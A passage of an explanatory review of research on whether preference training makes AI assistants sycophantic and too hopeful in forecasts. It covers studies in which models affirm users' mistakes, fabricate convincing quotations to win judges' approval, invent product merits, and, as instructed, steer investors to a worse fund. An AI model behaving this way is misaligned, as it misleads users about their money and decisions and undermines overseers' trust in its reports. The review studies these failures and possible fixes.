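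One explanation is that users expect an assistant to take their side and correct for it. If people treated hopeful forecasts this way, an owner who heard "62%" might lower it to something nearer the truth, and the last step in the argument would be weak. But this works only when users know roughly how large the slant is. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are consistent with this, since people who used AI less than weekly benefited less from the conversation. Users have heard jokes for years about chatbots that praise every idea, but it is much less obvious that they know to subtract ten points from a probability.

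Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared AI with human advisers directly, partly because they doubted the human answers used for the 49% figure. Most of those answers came from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. The study had 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, or with no advice.

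People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. They also rated it as more sycophantic, and it did affirm what the person planned to do more often, in 87% of conversations compared with 47% for the humans. Advisers who seemed more sycophantic also seemed less manipulative, whether they were human or AI. However, the AI wrote about 525 words per conversation and the humans about 65, so people probably rated the AI more highly partly because it seemed to put in more effort.

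None of this clearly changed what people did. The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences could be due to chance. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed an effect of several pounds, so it is weak evidence that AI advice has no effect. It does show that a large difference in ratings can occur without an equally large difference in behaviour.

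When Maier and colleagues simply asked the model how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversation with real people, the amounts it suggested for the charity averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. This was a large shift toward what ordinary people want to hear. Such a shift may be reasonable tact in a moral choice, because the right donation depends partly on the giver, but it would be an error in a stock forecast.

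### A chatbot with instructions to promote the worse fund

People do act on AI advice about money, at least in some settings. In three experiments with real incentives and 1,176 participants, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) found that people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes experiments with one of Germany's largest savings banks, in which customers followed AI advice more closely when a human banker acted as an intermediary. The banker made customers more comfortable with the decision, according to HEC Paris, the business school where two of the researchers work. Trusted fund managers provide nervous savers with much the same reassurance.

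In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested the effects of bad advice. Participants first decided how much of 100 units of play money, convertible into real pay, to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

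Because both funds track the same index, the market's performance doesn't affect which one is better. For someone investing 45 units per period, the first fund is better, since (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. The second fund is better above about 67 units, and for someone investing all 100 it yields 91.2 against 89.2. Although the calculation is short, 36% of people who had no advice chose the worse fund.

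Greubel and colleagues had other participants talk to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They instructed it to promote either the better fund or the worse one, but gave it no arguments to use. In a check with neutral instructions, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time, so any bad advice in the experiment came from the instructions. In other groups, the adviser was a paid participant who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund. Without advice, 64% did.

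| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral description | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, described as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person | 80% | 49% |
| Financial professional | 82% | 38% |

The final sample of 3,700 people includes those who played banks and advisers. The drop from 64% to 34% comes from comparing 300 investors without advice with about 300 who talked to the neutral chatbot while it promoted the worse fund. The effect is still very large. Understanding the problem gave investors little protection. Those who put in 67 units or more chose correctly 88% of the time on their own, but only 48% of the time after the chatbot argued for the worse fund. The financial professionals misled investors nearly as much as the chatbot did, and the difference could be chance because only 200 investors were in that group.

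The experiment shows that users are poor at detecting bad advice, but it doesn't test whether training makes models give it, because the experimenters told the chatbot to push the worse fund. The chatbot could also do this without inflating a forecast, since both funds tracked the same index and differed only in fees.

The ratings are relevant to training, though. On a five-point scale, investors gave the neutral chatbot an average of 4.08 for satisfaction when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Investors rated the better advice higher, but advice that led most people to a losing choice still scored well above the middle of the scale. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms could use unusually low satisfaction as a warning sign. A gap this small might help firms flag a bad system across thousands of conversations, but it would seldom identify a bad answer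 in a single conversation.

Disclosure made no detectable difference to how readily investors followed the chatbot. Those who used the "bank's" chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. But the notice didn't reveal which fund earned the bonus, so a suspicious investor couldn't tell which way to correct.

More specific information may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for an assigned position on an issue. One group saw only a label identifying the chatbot as AI. Another also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position to argue for, the method to use and the order to hide its aim. Disclosing the instructions made the chatbot less persuasive.

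That remedy works only if there are instructions to show. If preference training had made an assistant too hopeful, nothing in its prompt would show it, and the developer might not know either. Someone would first have to measure how biased the assistant's forecasts are, and in whose favour, to give users an equally specific warning.

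## Preference data and training experiments

If raters favour hopeful answers, that preference should be detectable in their past choices and in the reward models and assistants trained on those choices. Researchers have looked for such preferences, but mostly for agreement and confidence rather than hope. Some have also changed the reward to see whether the trained model becomes more accurate.

### What raters chose

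Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy began with 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's public helpfulness data, in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier, more authoritative or closer to the user's own beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen, with the other features held equal. Their estimates predicted people's choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

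No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so the data rewarded both agreement and accuracy.

GPT-4 also marked which answer in each pair was "more optimistic". The six-point limit applies to this feature too, so if raters preferred optimism at all, they chose an optimistic answer over an otherwise equal one at most about 56 times in 100. That is close to the 55 in the invented stock example. At $\beta = 10$, a rate of 56 in 100 would raise the hopeful share from 30% to 83%.

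The limit is only a rough guide to forecasts, because GPT-4 judged the tone of whole answers to all kinds of requests, and a cheerful recipe could count as much as an optimistic forecast. Raters might care much more about optimism in a number, or not at all. The statistical method also pulled every estimate toward zero. Friendliness and empathy were separate features, which helps distinguish optimism from warmth.

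### A correction against a convincing mistake

Anthropic's researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as "inflation is always bad", and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They scored replies with Claude 2's reward model. A convincing reply that agreed with the user outscored a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually outscored the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

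The agreeing replies had a large advantage because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts, but explaining the correction still made a big difference. An accurate forecast may also need an explanation. A reply that gives only "42%" could lose badly to a persuasive case for 75%, but it might win if it also described what happened to similar stocks.

Crowd-workers compared replies that agreed with a misconception with replies that corrected it and explained why. They also tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't use the internet to check them. Forecasts are probably at least as difficult to judge as the harder misconceptions, because even a rater with internet access can't look up what a stock will do.

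Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant became less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or wrong attribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to accept wrong attributions. It also showed more "feedback sycophancy", which means praising a text more when the user likes it or wrote it.

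Feedback sycophancy is the closest of these behaviours to false hope. A user who says "I wrote this argument" presumably hopes it is good but hasn't said that it is. The measure combines these users with others who say they like the text, so it can't separate the effect of users' hopes from that of their stated opinions. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training also contribute to sycophancy.

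The researchers also found a simple partial remedy. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, then used the same reward model to score the replies. Picking answers by these scores produced less sycophancy. A similar request for accurate odds might help with forecasts, but only if the reward model can distinguish accurate odds from inflated ones.

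### Measured reward gaps

Shapira and colleagues measured, for each question, the gap in reward between answers that agreed with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. A language model wrote 64 answers of each kind per question, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so a bigger reward model didn't solve the problem within this range.

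They then tested whether gaps measured on one model's answers predicted how best-of-N selection would affect a different model's answers. The gaps predicted the direction of the effect, consistent with the theory. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common where the gap favoured agreement and rarer where it favoured correction.

These were factual questions, not forecasts. Corrections scored higher on 60 to 70% of them, perhaps because the reward models could identify the right answer, or at least a good explanation of it. They can't determine whether a particular stock will recover, so they may favour accurate answers less often on forecasts. But a user asking for a forecast has less to be wrong about, so there may also be less pressure to agree. The 30 to 40% figure could therefore be too high or too low for forecasts.

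The gaps may also partly reflect style. Shapira and colleagues instructed the model writing the agreeing answers to support the user and never admit that the user could be wrong. For the corrections, they asked for careful checking. They acknowledge that the reward models might have scored the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging tone or lack of hedging, and they didn't control for length.

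### Extra credit for sounding sure

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects reward models' scores. They took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line giving confidence in the answer as a random number, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for answers that people had rejected. When a good answer was marked with low confidence and a bad one with high confidence, the reward models scored the bad one higher much more often than they did without the added lines.

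This evidence is cleaner than any available on hope, and it matches the confidence heuristic in people. Like that heuristic, the bias would favour confident predictions of ruin as much as confident predictions of recovery.

Leng and colleagues also trained models on these rewards. The table shows the expected calibration error for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. To calculate this error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the difference between each group's average confidence and the percentage of its answers that were right, and average the differences.

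| Question set | Before training | Ordinary training | Ordinary reward model, confidence requested | Corrected reward model | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams | 9 points | 7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Common sense | 21 | 17 | 22 | 12 | 5 |
| Professional knowledge | 43 | 41 | 50 | 38 | 33 |
| Common misconceptions | 46 | 43 | 55 | 40 | 35 |

Ordinary preference training made this model's calibration slightly better on these four question sets, although Leng and colleagues conclude that such training makes calibration worse. One reason for the improvement is that the model answered more questions correctly after training. A model whose stated confidence is nearly always 90% becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises toward 90%.

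The third column of results is a fairer test of the biased reward, because a quarter of the single-turn training prompts in this version asked for a confidence score. The reward model's bias toward high scores could therefore influence what the model learned. Calibration was worse after training than before it on all four sets shown, and on five of six overall.

The last two columns show Leng and colleagues' remedies. In the first, they trained the reward model further, so that it gave higher scores to confidence on answers people had chosen and to doubt on answers people had rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score:

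$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the answer's score with the confidence line removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At 90% stated confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. Both remedies produced about the same accuracy and general chat quality as ordinary training.

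Neither formula uses the correct answers, which makes both easier to use but means they can only correct false confidence. They judge answers by the reward model's ranking, or by the raters' choices behind it. If hopeful forecasts score above average, the second formula gives the model extra reward for stating them confidently, so a developer who used it to fix overconfidence could end up with more false hope.

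### Judges who approved more wrong answers

A reward model's mistakes matter less if people can spot them in the finished model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

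Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people approve their output more often. The table shows the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as right, counting only the cases where the models were wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of people's verdicts on such answers | 6 points | 41% | 65% |
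| Story questions | Model of general chat preferences | 9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | Two simple tests of the program | 14 points | 30% | 48% |

The trained models had become better at arguing for wrong answers. The story model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing afterward. In one case the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. An assistant could defend an overly optimistic stock forecast in the same way.

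However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward model did not receive the stories, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good, not whether the answer was correct. The model in training received stories cut so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

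Chandna and Fluri's team reran the version that used general chat preferences. They used the full stories and a newer Llama model, and let the model reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer setup but cut the stories short again, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges or rerun the other two versions, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also missing their endings.

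Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people on questions that someone can check. The flaw matters less for forecasts. A person who rates a two-year stock forecast today is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. The comparison isn't exact, since the rater could still check the forecast against the record of similar stocks. But the corrected experiment suggests that a model has much less incentive to learn persuasion when the reward can reflect whether an answer is true, which approval of a forecast usually can't.

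Wen and colleagues' results support this. When they trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often.

### Waiting for the purchase to arrive

Showing raters what happened can help them detect the truth. Liang and colleagues did this with their shopping assistants, and the hindsight-trained assistant kept its good ratings after people learned what they had bought. They also scored how much customers benefited, with 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, less if the customer paid more than necessary. Customers of the hindsight-trained assistant averaged 0.43, compared with −0.16 for customers of the assistant trained on immediate approval.

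Liang and colleagues call the first assistant's behaviour "positive illusion", meaning that it invented or exaggerated good points and left out bad ones. This is closer to false hope than anything else researchers have produced through preference training. The assistant's information listed some products' features as "not specified", so the assistant sometimes faced uncertainty, as a forecaster does. In most cases, though, it contradicted facts it had.

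A language model played the customer, so a human preference for good news is unlikely to have caused the illusion. The simulated customer probably rewarded good news because it treated the news as true.

In simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice, as in shopping, training on immediate approval raised satisfaction while reducing the real benefit. Training with hindsight increased the benefit. On tests the shopping assistants hadn't trained for, their average score for avoiding made-up facts fell slightly from 0.44 to 0.43 with training on immediate approval and rose to 0.50 with hindsight training. Their sycophancy score, where lower is better, changed little, rising from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate approval and falling to 0.667 with hindsight.

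People's first ratings were nearly the same with and without hindsight training, so it barely reduced immediate satisfaction. The main difficulty is building a realistic simulator. With one, hindsight training can remove false hope from forecasts, provided the reward measures the size of each error and not just a rater's satisfaction after one outcome.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training on right and wrong answers also has a calibration problem. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains in its review of earlier work that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike. Accuracy can therefore improve while calibration gets worse. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well and included that number in the reward:

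$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives a confidence of 60%, its average reward is 0.60 minus a penalty of 0.24, or 0.36. If it gives 95%, the average penalty rises to about 0.36 and the reward drops to about 0.24. Under the ordinary reward, it would average 0.60 in both cases.

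The formula gives a model no reason to seek a good confidence score by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so a more likely answer always gets a higher average reward. Some other standard scores lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence, a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence would get 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would average about −0.07.

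Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 questions, each with several paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on more questions of this kind and on six unfamiliar question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
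|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The improvement was smaller with training on mathematics, where the calibration error was 10 points instead of 26. A variant that first learned from examples of good reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration in the mathematics experiment but became much less accurate on unfamiliar questions. Later researchers have tried to refine the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

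Whether this removes false hope depends on the questions. On a geography question, $q$ is the model's confidence in its own answer, and lowering it corrects false confidence rather than false hope. But if a model answers yes to "Will this stock regain its peak within five years?" and gives a confidence of 75%, it has made a forecast. Scoring that forecast against what happened directly penalises an inflated number, so the same formula also corrects false hope.

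Training on factual questions alone might help forecasts a little, since calibration improved on unfamiliar question sets. But the remaining error of 21 points is nearly two-thirds of the gap between the hopeful 75% and the accurate 42%. A developer who wants accurate forecasts would do better to train on forecasts.

### Learning from events that have resolved

Several groups have trained models on events whose outcomes were known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained models this way and tested them on 1,265 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on future events. The models received news headlines only up to the date of each forecast. A combination of several trained forecasters was more accurate and better calibrated than the leading reasoning models of the time, and the researchers calculated that it could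 have made money on the market.

This kind of training needs no human raters. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a method in which the model makes a forecast from what was known at the time and is rewarded based on the later outcome. The method substantially improved both calibration and accuracy over the original models. Model size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to good forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that one model with 14 billion parameters matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated.

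More recent work has moved from single forecasts to repeated ones. The agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) researches the same event at several dates before it resolves, and the outcome then determines the reward for its decisions at each date. This setup would suit the case of the fallen stock, whose owner may ask again when it has fallen 60% and then 75%. An assistant that had learned to please might repeat its first answer, whereas a good forecaster would lower the odds of recovery each time.

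Real outcomes are a noisy training signal, however. Luck affects a single Brier score far more than a ten-point bias does, so the model needs to train on a great many events. Two other problems, according to the survey, are that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely justifies what happened, and that resolved questions may already appear in the model's pretraining data.

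Training on a broad set of resolved events should remove a general bias toward predicting good outcomes, because inflated forecasts lose reward on average. It may not remove a bias toward the outcome a particular user wants, because betting-market questions don't include personal details, such as that the person asking has lost half their savings. A model could learn to answer 42% when given only the question and still tell a worried user 60%, particularly if other training had rewarded it for comforting people.

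The obvious remedy is to train the model on the same resolved question asked by a worried owner, a short seller and a bystander, and to score all the forecasts against the same outcome. Any shift toward the user's hopes would then lower the model's reward.

### Mixing accuracy with approval

Developers are unlikely to train a general assistant on accuracy alone, because people also want answers that are clear, relevant and kind. If the reward for approval favors hopeful answers, adding a reward for accuracy reduces false hope but may not eliminate it.

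In the earlier example of a stock with a 42% chance of recovery, raters' preference adds 0.20 to the reward for a forecast of 75%. If we assume for simplicity that this extra reward grows in proportion to the exaggeration, each point above 42% adds about 0.006. The average Brier penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a one-point exaggeration adds 0.0001 to the penalty and a 33-point exaggeration adds 0.11. The first few points of false hope therefore add almost no penalty.

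If the developer adds the two rewards with equal weight, the forecast with the highest total reward is about 72%, hardly better than before. Multiplying the accuracy reward by 5 lowers that forecast to 48%, and multiplying it by 20 lowers it to between 43% and 44%. The exaggeration is inversely proportional to the weight on accuracy, so it shrinks but never reaches zero. These figures ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they depend on the scale of the reward model's scores.

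A developer could avoid the trade-off by training the forecast separately from raters' preferences. The model would be rewarded for the accuracy of its stated probability, and raters would compare only answers that give the same probability, so their choices could reward clarity and sympathy but not a more hopeful forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes a related method, DCPO, which trains the part of an answer that states confidence separately from the reasoning, because rewards for accuracy and calibration can conflict. Raters might still favour reasoning that makes a 42% chance sound like good news, but the user would at least see the right probability.

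## Tests of finished models: are their forecasts too hopeful?

Training experiments show how an assistant could become too hopeful. Researchers can test whether finished assistants are too hopeful by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Stock returns suit this test because the record is long and undisputed.

### Stock forecasts and actual returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They picked 10,000 random combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. For each one, they gave the model ten years of monthly returns, without the company's name, and asked it to forecast the stock's return for the next month. The forecasts averaged 2.2%, while the returns in the prompts averaged 1.4% a month and the stocks went on to earn an average of 1.15%. Compounded over a year, the average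 forecast comes to about 30% and the average actual return to about 15%.

These forecasts were too favourable, but nobody in the prompts owned the stock, so the model can't have been responding to a user's hopes. Chen and colleagues partly explain the error by noting that GPT-4o rarely forecast a loss. For example, if the right forecasts for three stocks are −1%, 1% and 3%, raising the lowest to zero lifts the average from 1% to 1.3%. The model may have learned the textbook idea that investors should expect a positive return for taking risk. Raters who like good news could also have taught it to give optimistic forecasts for every stock. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include a base model for comparison.

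GPT-4o was not badly overconfident. Chen and colleagues also asked it for a low and a high figure that should contain the return 80% of the time, and 76.9% of returns fell between them. The 10th and 90th percentiles of each stock's past returns would have captured 79.0%, while company executives in an earlier survey did much worse. Both of GPT-4o's figures tended to be lower than those percentiles, so its optimism about the average outcome didn't extend to the best and worst cases.

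GPT-4o also forecast that recent trends would continue. Chen and colleagues gave it data from more than 1,200 contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do the following week. Like the people, GPT-4o gave higher ranks to stocks with higher recent returns, although those stocks tended to do slightly worse the next week. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same pattern in monthly forecasts, where each extra percentage point of return in the previous month raised the forecast by about 0.39 points.

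A model that follows trends should forecast further losses for a stock that has just halved, so following trends isn't the same as being hopeful. However, GPT-4o gave recent gains more weight than recent losses, while people did the opposite. Models also don't follow trends in every setting. When *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave models written arguments for and against investments instead of columns of returns, most preferred contrarian strategies, which bet against the recent trend.

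### Newer models predict too many gains

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, tested more recent models on 396 forecasts of stock returns for large US companies, over periods from one day to six months. The models could look up prices, indicators and news from before the decision date. GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 predicted a gain 69% to 70% of the time, while the stocks rose 51% of the time.

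A forecaster can predict too many gains without being optimistic. If every stock has a 52% chance of rising, an accurate forecaster who has to pick a direction will say "up" every time. But Guo and colleagues kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time pointed toward what later happened, so a good forecaster should have spotted most of the falls. Assuming that GPT-5.6 never forecast exactly zero, the published percentages imply that it correctly called about 96% of the rises but only about 59% of the falls, so its mistakes were mostly too hopeful.

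The forecasts were also small, typically 37% to 44% of the actual move. Guo and colleagues count this as a weakness because their score rewards matching the size. But a cautious forecaster would also predict small moves, since much of any stock's movement is luck. A model that forecast +1% on 69% of the stocks and −1% on the rest would average only about +0.4%. The models may therefore lean toward gains without expecting unrealistically large ones, as GPT-4o did.

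Guo and colleagues then trained two smaller models on past stock returns. The share of forecasts that predicted a gain fell from 76% to 55% for one model and from 72% to 54% for the other, close to the 51% of cases in which there was a gain. This supports the idea that training on known outcomes removes a general lean toward good news, though these prompts also had no user with a stake in the forecast.

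### Calls made as the market moved

A model tested on old data may have seen the outcome during training. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, avoided this by recording three models' daily calls on 24 large US stocks, most of them technology companies, from February to November 2026. Of the calls to buy or sell, 98% of Claude's were Buy, as were 92% of Gemini's and 73% of DeepSeek's. When all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day, all three calls were Buy at least 95% of the time, even when the market had fallen over the previous month.

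These percentages exaggerate how bullish the models were, because Zhang didn't count "hold" as a call. A model that answered "hold" in doubtful cases would appear to recommend buying almost everything. Buying might also have been reasonable, since the stocks' 20-day returns were positive 53% of the time when the market had been calm and 62% of the time after a fall. In calm periods, however, only 48% of Claude's calls and 50% of Gemini's were right, so the models weren't picking out better stocks.

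Zhang calculates that the three models were worth about 1.03 independent advisers, using the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, here 0.96. The correlation is so high mainly because models that all say "buy" are right or wrong together. Still, an investor who asks several assistants and finds that they agree should not take this as strong confirmation.

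The models may agree because they draw on similar sources. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models long reports by financial analysts and found that when a report included the analyst's rating, the models moved toward it, even if the researchers had made it up. A model that reads bullish research could become bullish without any influence from human raters.

Models' long-range forecasts also differ little from one another. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that forecasts of the US stock market's average return over ten years had a standard deviation of about four percentage points among retail investors and less than one point among models. The investors expected funds that choose investments on environmental and social grounds to lag the market by about two points a year, but the models expected these funds to beat it. This is a favourable view of one kind of investment, and its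 accuracy can't be checked for years.

### OptimismBench

Stocks are only a small part of what people ask about. Cho and Koshiyama's *OptimismBench* has ten scenarios each on everyday life, study, work, business, health habits and public policy. In one scenario, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing shop is thinking of selling online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online shop, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering that way. The model estimates the chance that online sales become profitable and, in a separate prompt, the chance that they don't.

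The score, called Skew, is the sum of the two percentages minus 100. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They tested 16 models from eight companies, asking each question five or ten times. Fourteen models had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative scores. The scores barely changed with the detail of the instructions or the randomness of the models' answers, and they differed far more between models than between languages.

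Skew measures something stable, but it isn't optimism, because swapping the probabilities of success and failure doesn't change the sum. A model scores +10 whether it gives success 70% and failure 40% or success 40% and failure 70%.

Cho and Koshiyama's own examples have this problem. They introduce the method with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its forecast makes success more than four times as likely as failure, but its Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic. In another example, GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama call this response pessimistic because the two numbers add up to 92.

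A better summary of what the model expects is the average of its two estimates of success, one stated directly and one implied by its estimate of failure:

$$\text{combined estimate} = \frac{P(\text{success}) + \big(100 - P(\text{failure})\big)}{2}$$

This gives 76% for the student. The paper's appendix has separate averages for success and failure for six models, from fewer runs, so the same calculation is possible for them.

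| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by 20.8 points on Skew but by only 3.5 points in their forecasts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic, predict success slightly less often than the "pessimistic" Sonnet does. Three of the five "optimistic" models in the table rate failure as more likely than success.

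The main result should be that 14 of the 16 models give probabilities for success and failure that add up to more than 100%. The exceptions are two of Anthropic's larger models, whose probabilities add up to less than 100%. Totals above 100% fit the tendency of some models to affirm whatever a question proposes, but they don't show that most models are optimistic.

The combined estimates can't show this either. Cho and Koshiyama invented the scenarios, so nobody knows how often such shops make money online. All six models' forecasts would be too hopeful if such ventures succeed 40% of the time, and too gloomy if they succeed 60% of the time. The paper calls Sonnet's estimates of failure nearly accurate because they are close to 50%, but nothing suggests that half of the scenarios should end in failure.

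A high Skew could still mislead a user who asks only one question. If they asked how likely a plan is to work, GPT-5.4-mini would answer 57% on average and Sonnet 43%. If they asked how likely it is to fail, GPT-5.4-mini would give the gloomier answer. People probably ask about success more often when they care about a plan, so a model that favors whichever outcome the question names would give them hopeful answers even if it weren't biased toward good news.

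This matters for start-ups, where people seem more willing to accept inflated odds than for investments. The ten business scenarios, which include franchising and a product launch, come closest to testing this. Skew on these scenarios ranged from −6.5 for Sonnet to +15.2 for GPT-5.4-mini, but the paper gives no separate averages for success and failure. A better test would use plans from real companies that have since succeeded or failed, chosen so that the model couldn't recognise them.

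### Base models and chat models

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with the chat models built on them. Here, too, they report only Skew.

| Family | Pairs | Change in Skew from base to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

They conclude that post-training determines whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic, but the figures show only that it can greatly change how a model answers questions about a single outcome, and that the change differs between model families. The Gemma chat model, for example, has a Skew of +36, which means that on average it gives a 68% chance to whichever outcome the question names. It might give success 80% and failure 56%, for a combined estimate of 62%, or the reverse, for a combined estimate of 38%. Its Skew would be the same in both cases, so the published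 figures can't show whether post-training made it more hopeful.

Cho and Koshiyama have released all the models' responses, so another researcher could calculate the combined estimates without rerunning the models. The Mistral pair would be little help, because its base model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time. Two of the Llama base models gave one about 60% of the time.

Post-training raised Llama's Skew but lowered Qwen's, which still suggests that it doesn't always teach models to affirm whatever users ask about. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the reward used for Llama put more weight on helpfulness and the one for Qwen more on truthfulness, but they didn't test this by changing the reward alone. In the Reddit study, the chat version of Mistral 7B left a more bullish impression than its base version, which is more direct evidence that post-training can make a model more optimistic.

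### Does it matter whose plan it is?

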